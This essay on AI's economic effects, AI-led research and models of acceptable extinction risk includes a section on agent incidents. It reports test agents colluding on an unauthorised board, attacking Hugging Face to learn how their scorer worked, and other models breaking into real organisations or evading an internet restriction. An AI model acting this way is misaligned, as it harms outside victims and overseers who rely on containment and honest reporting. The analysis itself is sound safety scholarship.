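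So far, the jobs easiest to trace to AI are ones it has created, mostly in manual work. American factories cut 113,000 jobs in 2025 and added 101,000 in 2026, while construction firms cut 4,000 and then added 95,000. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) attributes these gains partly to data centre construction, on which spending reached a record annual rate of $105 billion in October. These jobs depend on the building boom continuing.

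Workers' record-low share of output looks more like what the automation models predict. Hourly pay rose 1.0% over the year after inflation, less than half as fast as productivity. But the share had been declining since about 2000, long before AI could write usable text, so the record low is weak evidence that AI is responsible.

### How widely firms use it

About 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data in the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026). The Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) puts the share at 22% eight months later. Gowder's summary of the Federal Reserve note for the non-profit SSTI points out that the Census Bureau changed its method in late 2025, so comparisons with figures from before the change are unreliable.

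American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries in which 69% of businesses said they used AI. This figure and the Census Bureau's could both be right, because the Census Bureau's share gives a two-person florist the same weight as Walmart, while surveys of finance chiefs tend to reach companies large enough to have one. "Using AI" can also mean anything from rebuilding a business around it to paying for a chatbot that one employee uses occasionally.

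How intensively firms use AI matters more than whether they use it. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and called adoption "widespread but shallow". The executives believed that AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than they thought. Similarly, METR's programmers thought AI sped them up when it actually slowed them down. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that executives increasingly mention AI when they explain productivity gains on earnings calls. They have a reason to do so whether or not AI caused the gains, because investors like to hear it.

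Software firms have gone furthest in using AI, so they may be the best preview of what other firms will experience. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to use AI to double their output. Developers there submit each code change as a "pull request", which a colleague would normally check. By the end of the study, AI was writing about 90% of these requests, and there were 3.1 times as many as in early 2025.

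The number of changes had tripled, but the number of people checking them had grown only 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the checking. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of changes that no person reviewed must therefore have risen roughly ninefold.

The code didn't obviously get worse. Developers each submitted 1.8 times as many changes as before but reversed only 1.4 times as many, so a smaller proportion was reversed. But people can reverse only the mistakes they notice, and fewer people were checking. The evidence comes from one company compared with its own past, and the company had ordered the increase it then measured. Still, human supervision became the slow step and the firm reduced it, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear will happen on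 a larger scale.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Downloads showed no matching rise. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to try it, and AI had evidently sped up those steps much less. People also have limited time to use new apps.

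### The dispute over young workers

If AI is replacing any workers, they are most likely beginners in office jobs, because firms tend to give them the simple, well-defined tasks that AI does best. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. In their August 2026 update, they put this group's employment 19% below that of its peers. They also state in the update's title that there has been no widespread displacement.

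Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same pattern in Denmark, but Karger and colleagues point out that the decline among young Danish workers was not closely related to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If chatbots were replacing junior workers, firms with chatbots should have cut more junior jobs than firms without them.

This objection is serious but not decisive. Employees often use AI that their employer never officially adopted. A firm might also stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work next year, or because it has lost customers to a rival's AI. Still, the Danish result makes other explanations more plausible, such as the end of the hiring spree that followed the pandemic. Mihov calls AI an excuse for layoffs at technology companies that had recruited too many people. One executive whose company had blamed AI for its job cuts told him the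 cuts were really "right-sizing".

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that wages in occupations exposed to AI rose as employment fell, and a study by Davis found that wages in exposed industries had not fallen. If firms simply needed less of this work, there should have been downward pressure on wages. Firms may instead be employing fewer, more experienced people and giving them AI. In a Federal Reserve survey last spring, many firms said that AI had let them delay or avoid hiring. A hiring freeze hurts people who don't yet have a job far more than people who do, and it can last for years without any layoffs.

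Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compare occupations exposed to AI with less exposed ones, so a general hiring slump can't explain the whole American gap. AI is probably responsible for some of it, but how much is unclear. A 2025 study by Gimbel and colleagues found that the occupational mix of the whole workforce had hardly changed.

### Why big gains on tasks can leave small marks on output

Some of the explanation is multiplication. Suppose AI saves a quarter of the time on a fifth of the tasks in a job, and a fifth of all workers use it that way. The country then saves

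0.25 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.01,

or 1% of its working time. If this happens gradually over four years, productivity growth rises by a quarter of a point a year. Measured productivity growth rose by 1.5 points between the second and third quarters of 2026 alone, so nobody could pick out a change that small without many years of data. Weak links reduce the gain further when the time saved produces things that then wait for a slower step, as they did at He's software company.

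AI may also be lowering measured productivity for now. For example, a firm might have 100 workers who make 100 machines a year. If it takes ten workers off production to redesign the work around AI, the other 90 make 90 machines. Statisticians still count all 100 workers, so they record a 10% fall in productivity. The redesign is valuable, but the statistics leave it out because the firm made it for its own use. The following year, all 100 workers return to production and make 115 machines. Measured productivity rises by 28%, partly because the redesign was never counted as an investment.

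Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises. Furman thinks many firms are still in the dip. He says some American firms have hired people to work out how to use AI but have not yet benefited, most have barely started, and perhaps 10% have worked it out and gained a lot. Losses at firms still working it out can hide much of what the successful firms gain. He expects productivity growth eventually to rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, and dismisses the idea of 10% growth.

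Rinehart (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that American factories began switching from steam to electric power in the 1890s, but that electricity didn't overtake steam until around 1920 and the switch wasn't complete until the 1940s. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings before electric motors were much more useful than the steam engines they replaced.

The J-curve is hard to test early, because a useless technology would at first produce the same disappointing figures. *Uspeh umetne inteligence še ni uspeh gospodarstva*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, argues that slow productivity growth proves neither that AI has failed nor that a leap is coming. A better test is to follow the firms that adopted AI early. If Furman is right, more of them should join his successful 10% each year. If they stay at the bottom of the curve, the dip was a loss rather than an investment in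 later growth.

The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that share prices have responded strongly to news about AI, while output and employment show limited signs of broad transformation. Its economists propose watching whether that gap closes. It could close because output and employment change or because share prices fall.

### AI's share of AI research

The economic effects of AI would arrive much sooner if AI were speeding up its own development. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

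The two findings are more consistent than they seem. If people do as much research as before and the 26% that Claude leads is all additional, total research has grown by 35% (100/74 ≈ 1.35). Even if the extra work were as valuable as the rest, that would fall well short of doubling the pace. To double the total, Claude would have to lead half of all the work, and the new research would still have to share the same chips for experiments.

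Both findings come from Anthropic, and Claude models helped rate the work. A company might want to show investors a high number or regulators a low one, but Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the less exciting result alongside the more exciting one. METR's more recent estimate that the pace has doubled in a year covers only well-specified tasks.

OpenAI said in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

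Outsiders can check only what the companies publish. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects, and found traces of AI in 17% of the latest pull requests. Anthropic says Claude writes over 80% of its code. The figures are compatible because AI often leaves no trace, the study covered many organisations besides Anthropic, and companies keep their most important code private. The study also found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per line of code, whether or not AI had written it.

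### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, attackers broke into its systems, and the company announced the breach on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents and took steps to contain them.

OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability, and each agent was supposed to work in isolation. METR's independent investigation, published with OpenAI's technical report on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

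METR concluded that the main aim of the roughly 700 AIs involved was to understand how the program that scored them worked. They don't seem to have wanted money, or even the answers to the test.

This is worrying for several reasons. The agents attacked a real company that was not part of their assignment. They also cooperated, although OpenAI had designed its precautions assuming they couldn't, which is a problem for any safety plan that relies on AI systems to report on one another. And Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out who was responsible, even though OpenAI is one of the most experienced developers in the world and had both the motive and the money to monitor its agents. This casts doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that monitoring and cut-offs will keep AI under control.

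The incident is weaker evidence that AI systems seek power. OpenAI had set the agents to hacking, so only their choice of target and their cooperation were unintended. No known evidence suggests that they were trying to avoid being switched off. The 700 agents were also reading one another's messages, so their bad behaviour is closer to one case with many participants than to 700 independent cases.

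OpenAI bore most of the consequences, which included pausing some of its training and facing questions from the Senate. Hugging Face survived, and OpenAI stopped the agents once it knew about them.

### Other incidents, and how to count them

Ten days after OpenAI traced the attack, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents also probed American government websites over the summer. On 20 September, another agent got around a restriction on internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot.

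A mistake in setting up a test is a more ordinary failure than a conspiracy of agents. If a model is instructed to attack practice computers and somebody has accidentally connected it to real ones, it may be unable to distinguish them. The victims would still be harmed, and developers will presumably keep making mistakes, but engineers understand how to separate tests carefully from the internet. It is much less clear how to stop agents from focusing on how they are scored, because training rewards them for high scores.

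The number of incidents on this list depends on when companies look and what they admit, so the list doesn't establish a rising trend. Anthropic's break-ins went back to April but became public only at the end of July, so a count made in June would have missed them all. A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look more dangerous than one that does neither. Developers are also running far more agents than they did a year ago, and without knowing how many, nobody can say whether each agent is getting safer or more dangerous. The AI Security Institute's July test is a rare case where the public knows both the number of runs (122) and the number with unsanctioned actions (10).

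None of these incidents came near a catastrophe, even in Grey and Segerie's weaker sense of the word. That is welcome but less reassuring than it sounds, because even if AI agents like today's caused a catastrophe once a decade on average, there would be a 74% chance of getting through any three years without one. An extinction could never appear in the record, because nobody would survive to observe it.

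The incidents provide evidence about the early steps of the argument from misalignment. Developers have built systems that can act in the world, some of those systems have done things nobody intended, and in one case the developer took a week to find out. OpenAI could switch its agents off, and the incidents provide almost no evidence about the later steps, in which people try and fail to stop a system more capable than themselves.

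The economic figures have the same limit, because the tasks machines cannot yet do would keep the gains modest until machines did nearly everything. Productivity growth of 2.1% is therefore about what we would expect at this stage whether AI is a normal technology or will transform the economy in fifteen years.

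## Weighing prosperity against the risk of extinction

Better evidence could narrow estimates of how likely abundance and catastrophe are, but people would still have to decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept for a chance at abundance. Governments make similar decisions when they set speed limits or pay for medicines. American policymakers will spend about $10 million to prevent one expected death, a sum economists call the value of a statistical life. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses that figure to work out how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. An economics journal published a later version (Jones, 2024).

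### How long to run a dangerous machine

Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as people leave it on, but also has a chance δ of killing everyone each year. People decide in advance how many years, T, to run it before switching it off for good. To keep the mathematics simple, he supposes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that the survivors' consumption then stays constant. Expected welfare is proportional to

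e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀e^(gT).

The first term is the chance of surviving. Today's consumption is c₀, and u(c) measures how good a year of life is for someone who consumes c, with death at zero. Welfare is highest when

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

Here u′(c) is the benefit of one more dollar, so v(c) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by g but brings a chance δ of losing lives worth v(c). People should keep using AI as long as g is greater than δ × v(c).

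A typical American 40-year-old has about 40 years left, so valuing their remaining life at $10 million comes to $250,000 a year. Dividing that by average consumption of about $40,000 a year gives a v(c) of about 6.

Suppose g is 10% and δ is 1%, so g/δ is 10. Since 10 is more than 6, people should switch the AI on and run it until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on γ from the interest-rate formula. When someone's income doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

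| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplies by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If γ is 1, v(c) equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of c/c₀. It reaches 10 when consumption has multiplied by e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. That gain would far exceed the roughly 18-fold growth in American income per person since 1870, but there is a one-in-three chance that humanity would go extinct before reaching it. If γ is 2, v(c) equals 7c/c₀ − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

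If δ is 2% instead, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ. The dividing line is a risk of about 1.7% a year. Jones calls his two values of δ "completely made up", and nobody can measure the real risk precisely enough to know whether it is above or below that.

Faster growth makes little difference to a cautious society. At 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the rule for γ = 1 is to run the AI for 80 years and accept a 55% chance of extinction. For the more cautious γ = 2, it is to stop after about five years, with a cumulative risk just under 5%.

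The figure of 6 is for an average American. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption. That person would want to run the AI for about five years even at a 2% yearly risk of extinction, whereas the average American would refuse to start it. Most people in the world are poorer than the average American, and everyone would face the same risk of extinction.

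### The ceiling on what money can do

When γ is above 1, money can improve a year of life only up to a limit. On a scale where a year of average American life is worth 6, a year of unlimited wealth is worth at most 7 if γ is 2, and 6.5 if γ is 3. If γ is 1, there is no limit, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that implication unappealing, and economists more often assume a γ above 1.

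In his second model, society either never adopts the AI or adopts it and faces a one-time chance of immediate extinction instead of a yearly risk. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. These are the highest extinction risks worth accepting in this model.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
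|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

For γ = 2, welfare, measured in years of today's consumption, is 325 without AI, 342 with 10% growth and 350 with infinite consumption. Moving from 10% growth to infinite consumption adds only 8 because 10% growth soon brings people close to the ceiling. Halving the death rate as well as raising growth to 10% increases welfare to 458. This gain is larger because a second century of life is worth about as much as the first (before discounting), while a second million dollars is worth much less than the first.

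Even if AI halved the death rate but didn't raise growth, the acceptable risk for γ = 2 would be about 26%. So nearly all of the 29% in the table comes from longer life. On these assumptions, anyone who wants to justify a large gamble has to argue that AI will cure diseases or slow ageing, not just that it will make people rich.

The typical AI researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, which is almost exactly the limit for γ = 2 and 10% growth. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would be acceptable in every cell of the table.

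Inventions may raise the ceiling on how good a life money can buy. A medieval king, for example, couldn't have bought antibiotics at any price. Houlden (2024) attributes this objection to a fixed ceiling to Philip Trammell in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth with γ at 2 would rise from 7% to 19%.

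### Pausing, and growing without AI

Jones lists several things he left out. Spending on safety might lower the risk, a subject he took up in a later paper, and it might be best to wait until the risk has fallen as far as it can. His planner also treats the certain death of a tenth of humanity as no worse than a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, since losing a tenth of humanity would leave survivors who could rebuild. If they are right, all the limits in the table are too high.

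In Jones's first model, growth stops forever once people switch the AI off. Houlden lets the economy grow 2% a year without it, which makes running the AI less attractive. With γ close to 1, 10% growth under AI and a 1% yearly risk, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2, the planner no longer runs the AI at all.

Houlden then considers a six-month pause that reduces the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. With AI-driven growth of 30%, the pause improves welfare only if γ is near 1 and either the planner is patient or the risk falls to 0.9%. At best, the pause makes the future about 3% more valuable. When it doesn't improve welfare, it does slight harm, because it delays the benefits and a cautious planner would use the AI only briefly anyway.

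If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year throughout the pause, the best pause can be much longer. A patient planner with γ near 1 waits 13 years, until the yearly risk is 0.27%. Houlden at first found that more cautious planners shouldn't pause at all, but in August 2025 he reported an error in his code and said that, once it was corrected, pausing was worthwhile in some of those cases. He also points out that a pause helps only if someone uses the time to make AI safer.

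### When a year of life is worth $2 billion

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) are far less willing to take the risk. They consider an AI that takes over the important decisions from people. It may be misaligned from the start, or it may become misaligned as circumstances change and prevent people from correcting it. If each of these problems had a 30% chance, the chance of disaster after a takeover would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51%. In another scenario, the AI stops working after people have come to depend on machines that only it can operate.

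They assume that growth can explode only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise limit it. This excludes an outcome many people hope for, in which growth is very fast and people remain in charge.

In their baseline, a successful takeover brings 30% growth and γ is 2. They find that society should accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than about one in 100,000. Certain extinction would be acceptable only if it were at least 379 years away. With γ at 1, the maximum immediate risk rises to 45% and the minimum delay falls to 42 years.

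Jones's limit for the same γ is several per cent, even though he assumes slower growth. The difference comes mainly from the value of a year of life. Growiec and Prettner measure welfare from a minimum level of consumption at which life is no better than death, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $2 billion for an average American, which does not match how anyone behaves. Replacing the 47,000 with Jones's figure of 6 in the same calculation raises the acceptable risk from 0.001% to about 8% and reduces the 379 years to about 85.

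They also report that society could accept a 30% chance of immediate extinction and a further 30% chance of extinction at least 1,785 years away. This can't be right for γ = 2, because a planner who refuses a one-in-50,000 chance of immediate extinction would also refuse a 30% chance.

Their results for γ = 1 are more reliable because they imply that a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption. People would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds because an economy growing 30% a year would make up the loss in about seven years, although the first few would be miserable. If a year of life were worth 6 years of consumption, people would still give up about 80%.

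### Going slowly when mistakes are hard to undo

Caution can be the best policy even if there is no limit to how much wealth can improve welfare. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same, yet finds that society should adopt AI very gradually because it learns over time whether AI is dangerous.

In one model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, in which case some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. In one example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming it takes 20 years to arrive on average. If nothing has gone wrong after 20 years, the chance that a disaster is still coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Sectors where a disaster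 would do little damage should therefore adopt first, and the most dangerous ones should wait.

If the old technology grows 2% a year and the new one 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Adoption should be slower in the second case partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of the total benefit, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little of that benefit. The abstract of the journal version (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) limits this result to cases where the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

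The model can't describe explosive growth, because its calculations work only if growth is below its discount rate of 4%. It also assumes that society learns equally fast however little it uses the new technology. If dangers showed up mainly in use, society would learn much less by waiting. The model considers damage of one to five times a sector's output, which would be terrible but isn't extinction. It is therefore more useful for decisions about putting chatbots in schools than for decisions about building superintelligence.

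Without intervention, firms in the model adopt AI too quickly because they don't bear all the harm they cause. But uncertainty about the rules can also discourage innovation. Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo, which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

### People who can't afford to wait

About 170,000 people die every day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching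 superintelligence at once would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below

1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

This seems to come from a different world than Jones's single digits, but the two calculations are closely related. If extra money is worth nothing and only the length of life matters, both reduce to

highest acceptable risk = 1 − (ρ + m₁)/(ρ + m₀).

The yearly death rate is m₀ without the AI and m₁ with it, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

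| Assumption about life expectancy | Discount rate | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 100 years to 200 (Jones) | 1% | 25% |
| Rises from 40 years to 60 | None | 33% |
| Rises from 40 years to 1,400 | 3% | 44% |
| Rises from 40 years to 1,400 | 1% | 69% |
| Rises from 40 years to 1,400 (Bostrom) | None | 97% |

Whether the limit is high or low therefore depends most on whether a successful AI is assumed to give people far longer lives. Jones and Bostrom examine what would follow if it did, but neither has evidence that it would.

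Both also assume that extra years keep their value, unlike extra money. Bostrom admits that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once, but he adjusts for this only mildly. At the setting he uses, a life 35 times as long is about 14 times as good, which would still leave the limit at about 93%. He also considers the view that life has little more to offer after about seventy years, which would lower the limits greatly. He rejects it because people may be tired of life at 85 only because they are ill and lonely, and in his scenario they would be young again.

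The 97% assumes that the only alternative is never to build superintelligence. If people can wait while safety work reduces the risk at a rate r, they should launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, delaying AI by a year saves more lives through safety than it loses to ordinary death whenever the risk of extinction is above about 19%. The best wait is about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and about nine years if it starts at 50%.

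These figures are averages, and people's interests conflict. Someone with eight years left to live should want to launch once the risk falls to 54%, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait until it falls to 13%. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the wait, because people who are old, ill or poor have the least to lose.

He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore suggests moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full use, though he thinks a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

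In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this kind of argument for going faster "abhorrent". In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the paper to support acceleration even though it sets aside almost all the moral and practical problems. Someone defending the paper replied that its point of view was only one part of a plausible ethics. The online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also warns that the best timing would depend on other important factors, the largest of which is everyone who hasn't been born yet.

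### Counting future generations

In Jones's first model, caring more about future people doesn't change the acceptable risk, because they share in both the higher consumption and the loss if the world ends. In his second, it can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, reducing the discount rate lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more that people care about. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because vast numbers of future people would live longer too.

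Part of that 91% comes from holding the birth rate constant, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones shows that the argument doesn't depend on this assumption. If instead the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans, twice as many are alive at any time, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a 50% risk.

Jones's result depends on the assumption that people who refuse a dangerous AI will never get longer lives by a safer route. Suppose instead that humanity would otherwise last another 100,000 years, and that refusing the AI now would only delay longer lives by a century. The delay would affect 0.1% of that future, while a 1% risk of extinction would mean an expected loss of 1% of it. For anyone who counts future people equally, the expected loss from the gamble is then ten times the loss from waiting.

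Damon Binder takes this longer view in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). He models when to launch AI by weighing the risk of launching it against the risk that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys humanity first. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people would rationally accept a higher risk.

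Bostrom's launch rule can show how much it matters whom we count. For people now alive, the risk of waiting is their own death rate, 2.5% a year. For humanity as a whole, it is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, which is very roughly 0.1% by Toby Ord's estimates, cited by Growiec and Prettner. If a successful AI would remove this danger, and safety work again cuts the remaining AI risk by a tenth each year, the best waiting times are as follows.

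| AI extinction risk today | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait for all generations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 38 years |

Launching human-level AI at an extinction risk of about 19% would be best for people now alive, but waiting until the risk is below 1% would be best for humanity as a whole. People who agree completely about the technology could therefore disagree by decades about when to launch it, depending on whose interests they put first. The longer waits make sense only if safety research keeps progressing at the same pace throughout, but Bostrom expects it to slow once researchers have solved the easier problems.

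## The case for funding technical safety research

The waiting times that Bostrom and Houlden calculated assume that safety research keeps reducing the risk. Somebody has to pay for that research, which aims to make AI systems reliable, understandable and aligned with what people intend. People who want to spend much more on it now usually argue as follows:

1. The outcomes of human-level AI range from very good to irreversible.
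2. Nobody can say which outcome is coming, or when.
3. Research takes years, and so does building organisations that can do it.
4. Little money goes to it now.
5. Funders should therefore start early.

The claim that the outcomes differ so much needs the least defence. The argument works even if catastrophe is unlikely, as long as the chance isn't negligible.

Forecasters have often been wrong about AI's timing and social effects, but this unpredictability is a weaker reason to spend early than it sounds. People who can't predict what AI will be like also can't predict which research will make it safe. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* warns that methods which work for today's models "may not hold up tomorrow". A researcher who designed safeguards in 2022 for chatbots that answered immediately couldn't have tested them on reasoning models, which didn't exist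 yet.

Waiting also lets a funder learn which research will be useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder has $100 million and ten possible lines of research, only one of which will suit the AI that companies eventually build. If the funder splits the money evenly among them now, the right line gets $10 million. If the funder waits until the answer is clear, it gets all $100 million. Because the best projects are funded first, each extra dollar achieves less, so suppose that results grow with the square root of the money. Waiting then produces about 3.2 times as much useful research, so it is better if the chance that enough time will remain to do the research is above 32%.

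This example leaves out that research is one way to find out which line is right, and that a field with hardly any researchers can't make good use of $100 million when it arrives. Funders can also choose work that depends less on today's systems. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, the British fund behind those 60 grants. Its reason, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, was that some work should still be useful "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". The project's grants cover fields such as game theory, cryptography and computational complexity.

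The attack on Hugging Face provides the best evidence that organisations take years to build. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate its agents. One was Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory that had already spent years studying how to control AI systems that might be misaligned. Nobody could have founded a laboratory like that in the five weeks between OpenAI's discovery and the published reports. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* argues more generally that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money arriving in two years.

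The strongest case for early funding therefore supports building capacity more than it supports large projects tied to current models. It also rests on the unstated premise that spending on safety research makes AI safer, and how much to spend depends mostly on whether it does.

### What $10 million a life implies

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes it for granted that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it less dangerous. He again values a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth

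1% × $10 million = $100,000

per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger will arrive at some point in the next two decades, people could spread the payment over 20 years. That comes to $5,000 a year, which is nearly 6% of GDP, though Jones rounds it to 5%. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up almost 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. None of this places any value on future generations.

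The $100,000 is the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk. Real spending would remove only some of it, so Jones builds a model in which the risk falls as spending rises, but by less and less. His formula can be written as

remaining risk = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^(sT)].

Here δ₀ is the chance of extinction if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove. People spend a share s of GDP each year for T years. ξ is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove.

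His main case assumes a 1% risk that arrives in ten years. Spending could remove up to half of that risk, and an amount equal to one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the model's best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Since nobody knows the right values, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

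| Quantity | Main case | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money could remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of them, zero in 33.1%, and between the two in fewer than 2%. When Jones allowed the risk to be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. When he instead counted future people equal in number to those alive today, it was 18.4%.

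The 65.1% is the share of Jones's chosen ranges in which the model justifies spending 1% of GDP, not the probability that spending it would be right. Jones had almost no data to help him choose the range for effectiveness.

The model also seems to make a mistake, because it counts the benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of the cost. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The plan therefore costs about four times as much as its benefit is worth by Jones's own measure. Counting all ten years of cost changes the answer a great deal. The 7.2%, 15.8% and 12.5% in the table are Jones's own results, and the other figures come from solving his equations again.

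| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | Jones's model, 1% risk | All ten years of cost, 1% risk | All ten years of cost, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 15.8% | 0% | 8.3% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 0% | 8.8% |
| 99% | 6.9% | 2.2% | 5.5% |

With the full cost included, a 1% risk justifies spending only if the spending is extremely effective, and any spending would be justified in only roughly one simulation in six. Jones's 15.8% would be right for a risk of 10%. At 5%, the typical AI researcher's estimate, large budgets are still justified if spending is at least fairly effective. The budget can be smaller when spending is more effective, because less money then removes most of the danger.

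A simpler calculation doesn't need the model. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so spending $1 billion is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by at least one in 3.4 million. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years, or about $3.1 trillion, would have to reduce it by at least 0.09 percentage points, which would be almost a tenth of the total if the risk is 1%. It is fairly easy to believe that a well-chosen billion could achieve the smaller reduction, but nobody has shown how to achieve the larger one with $3.1 trillion.

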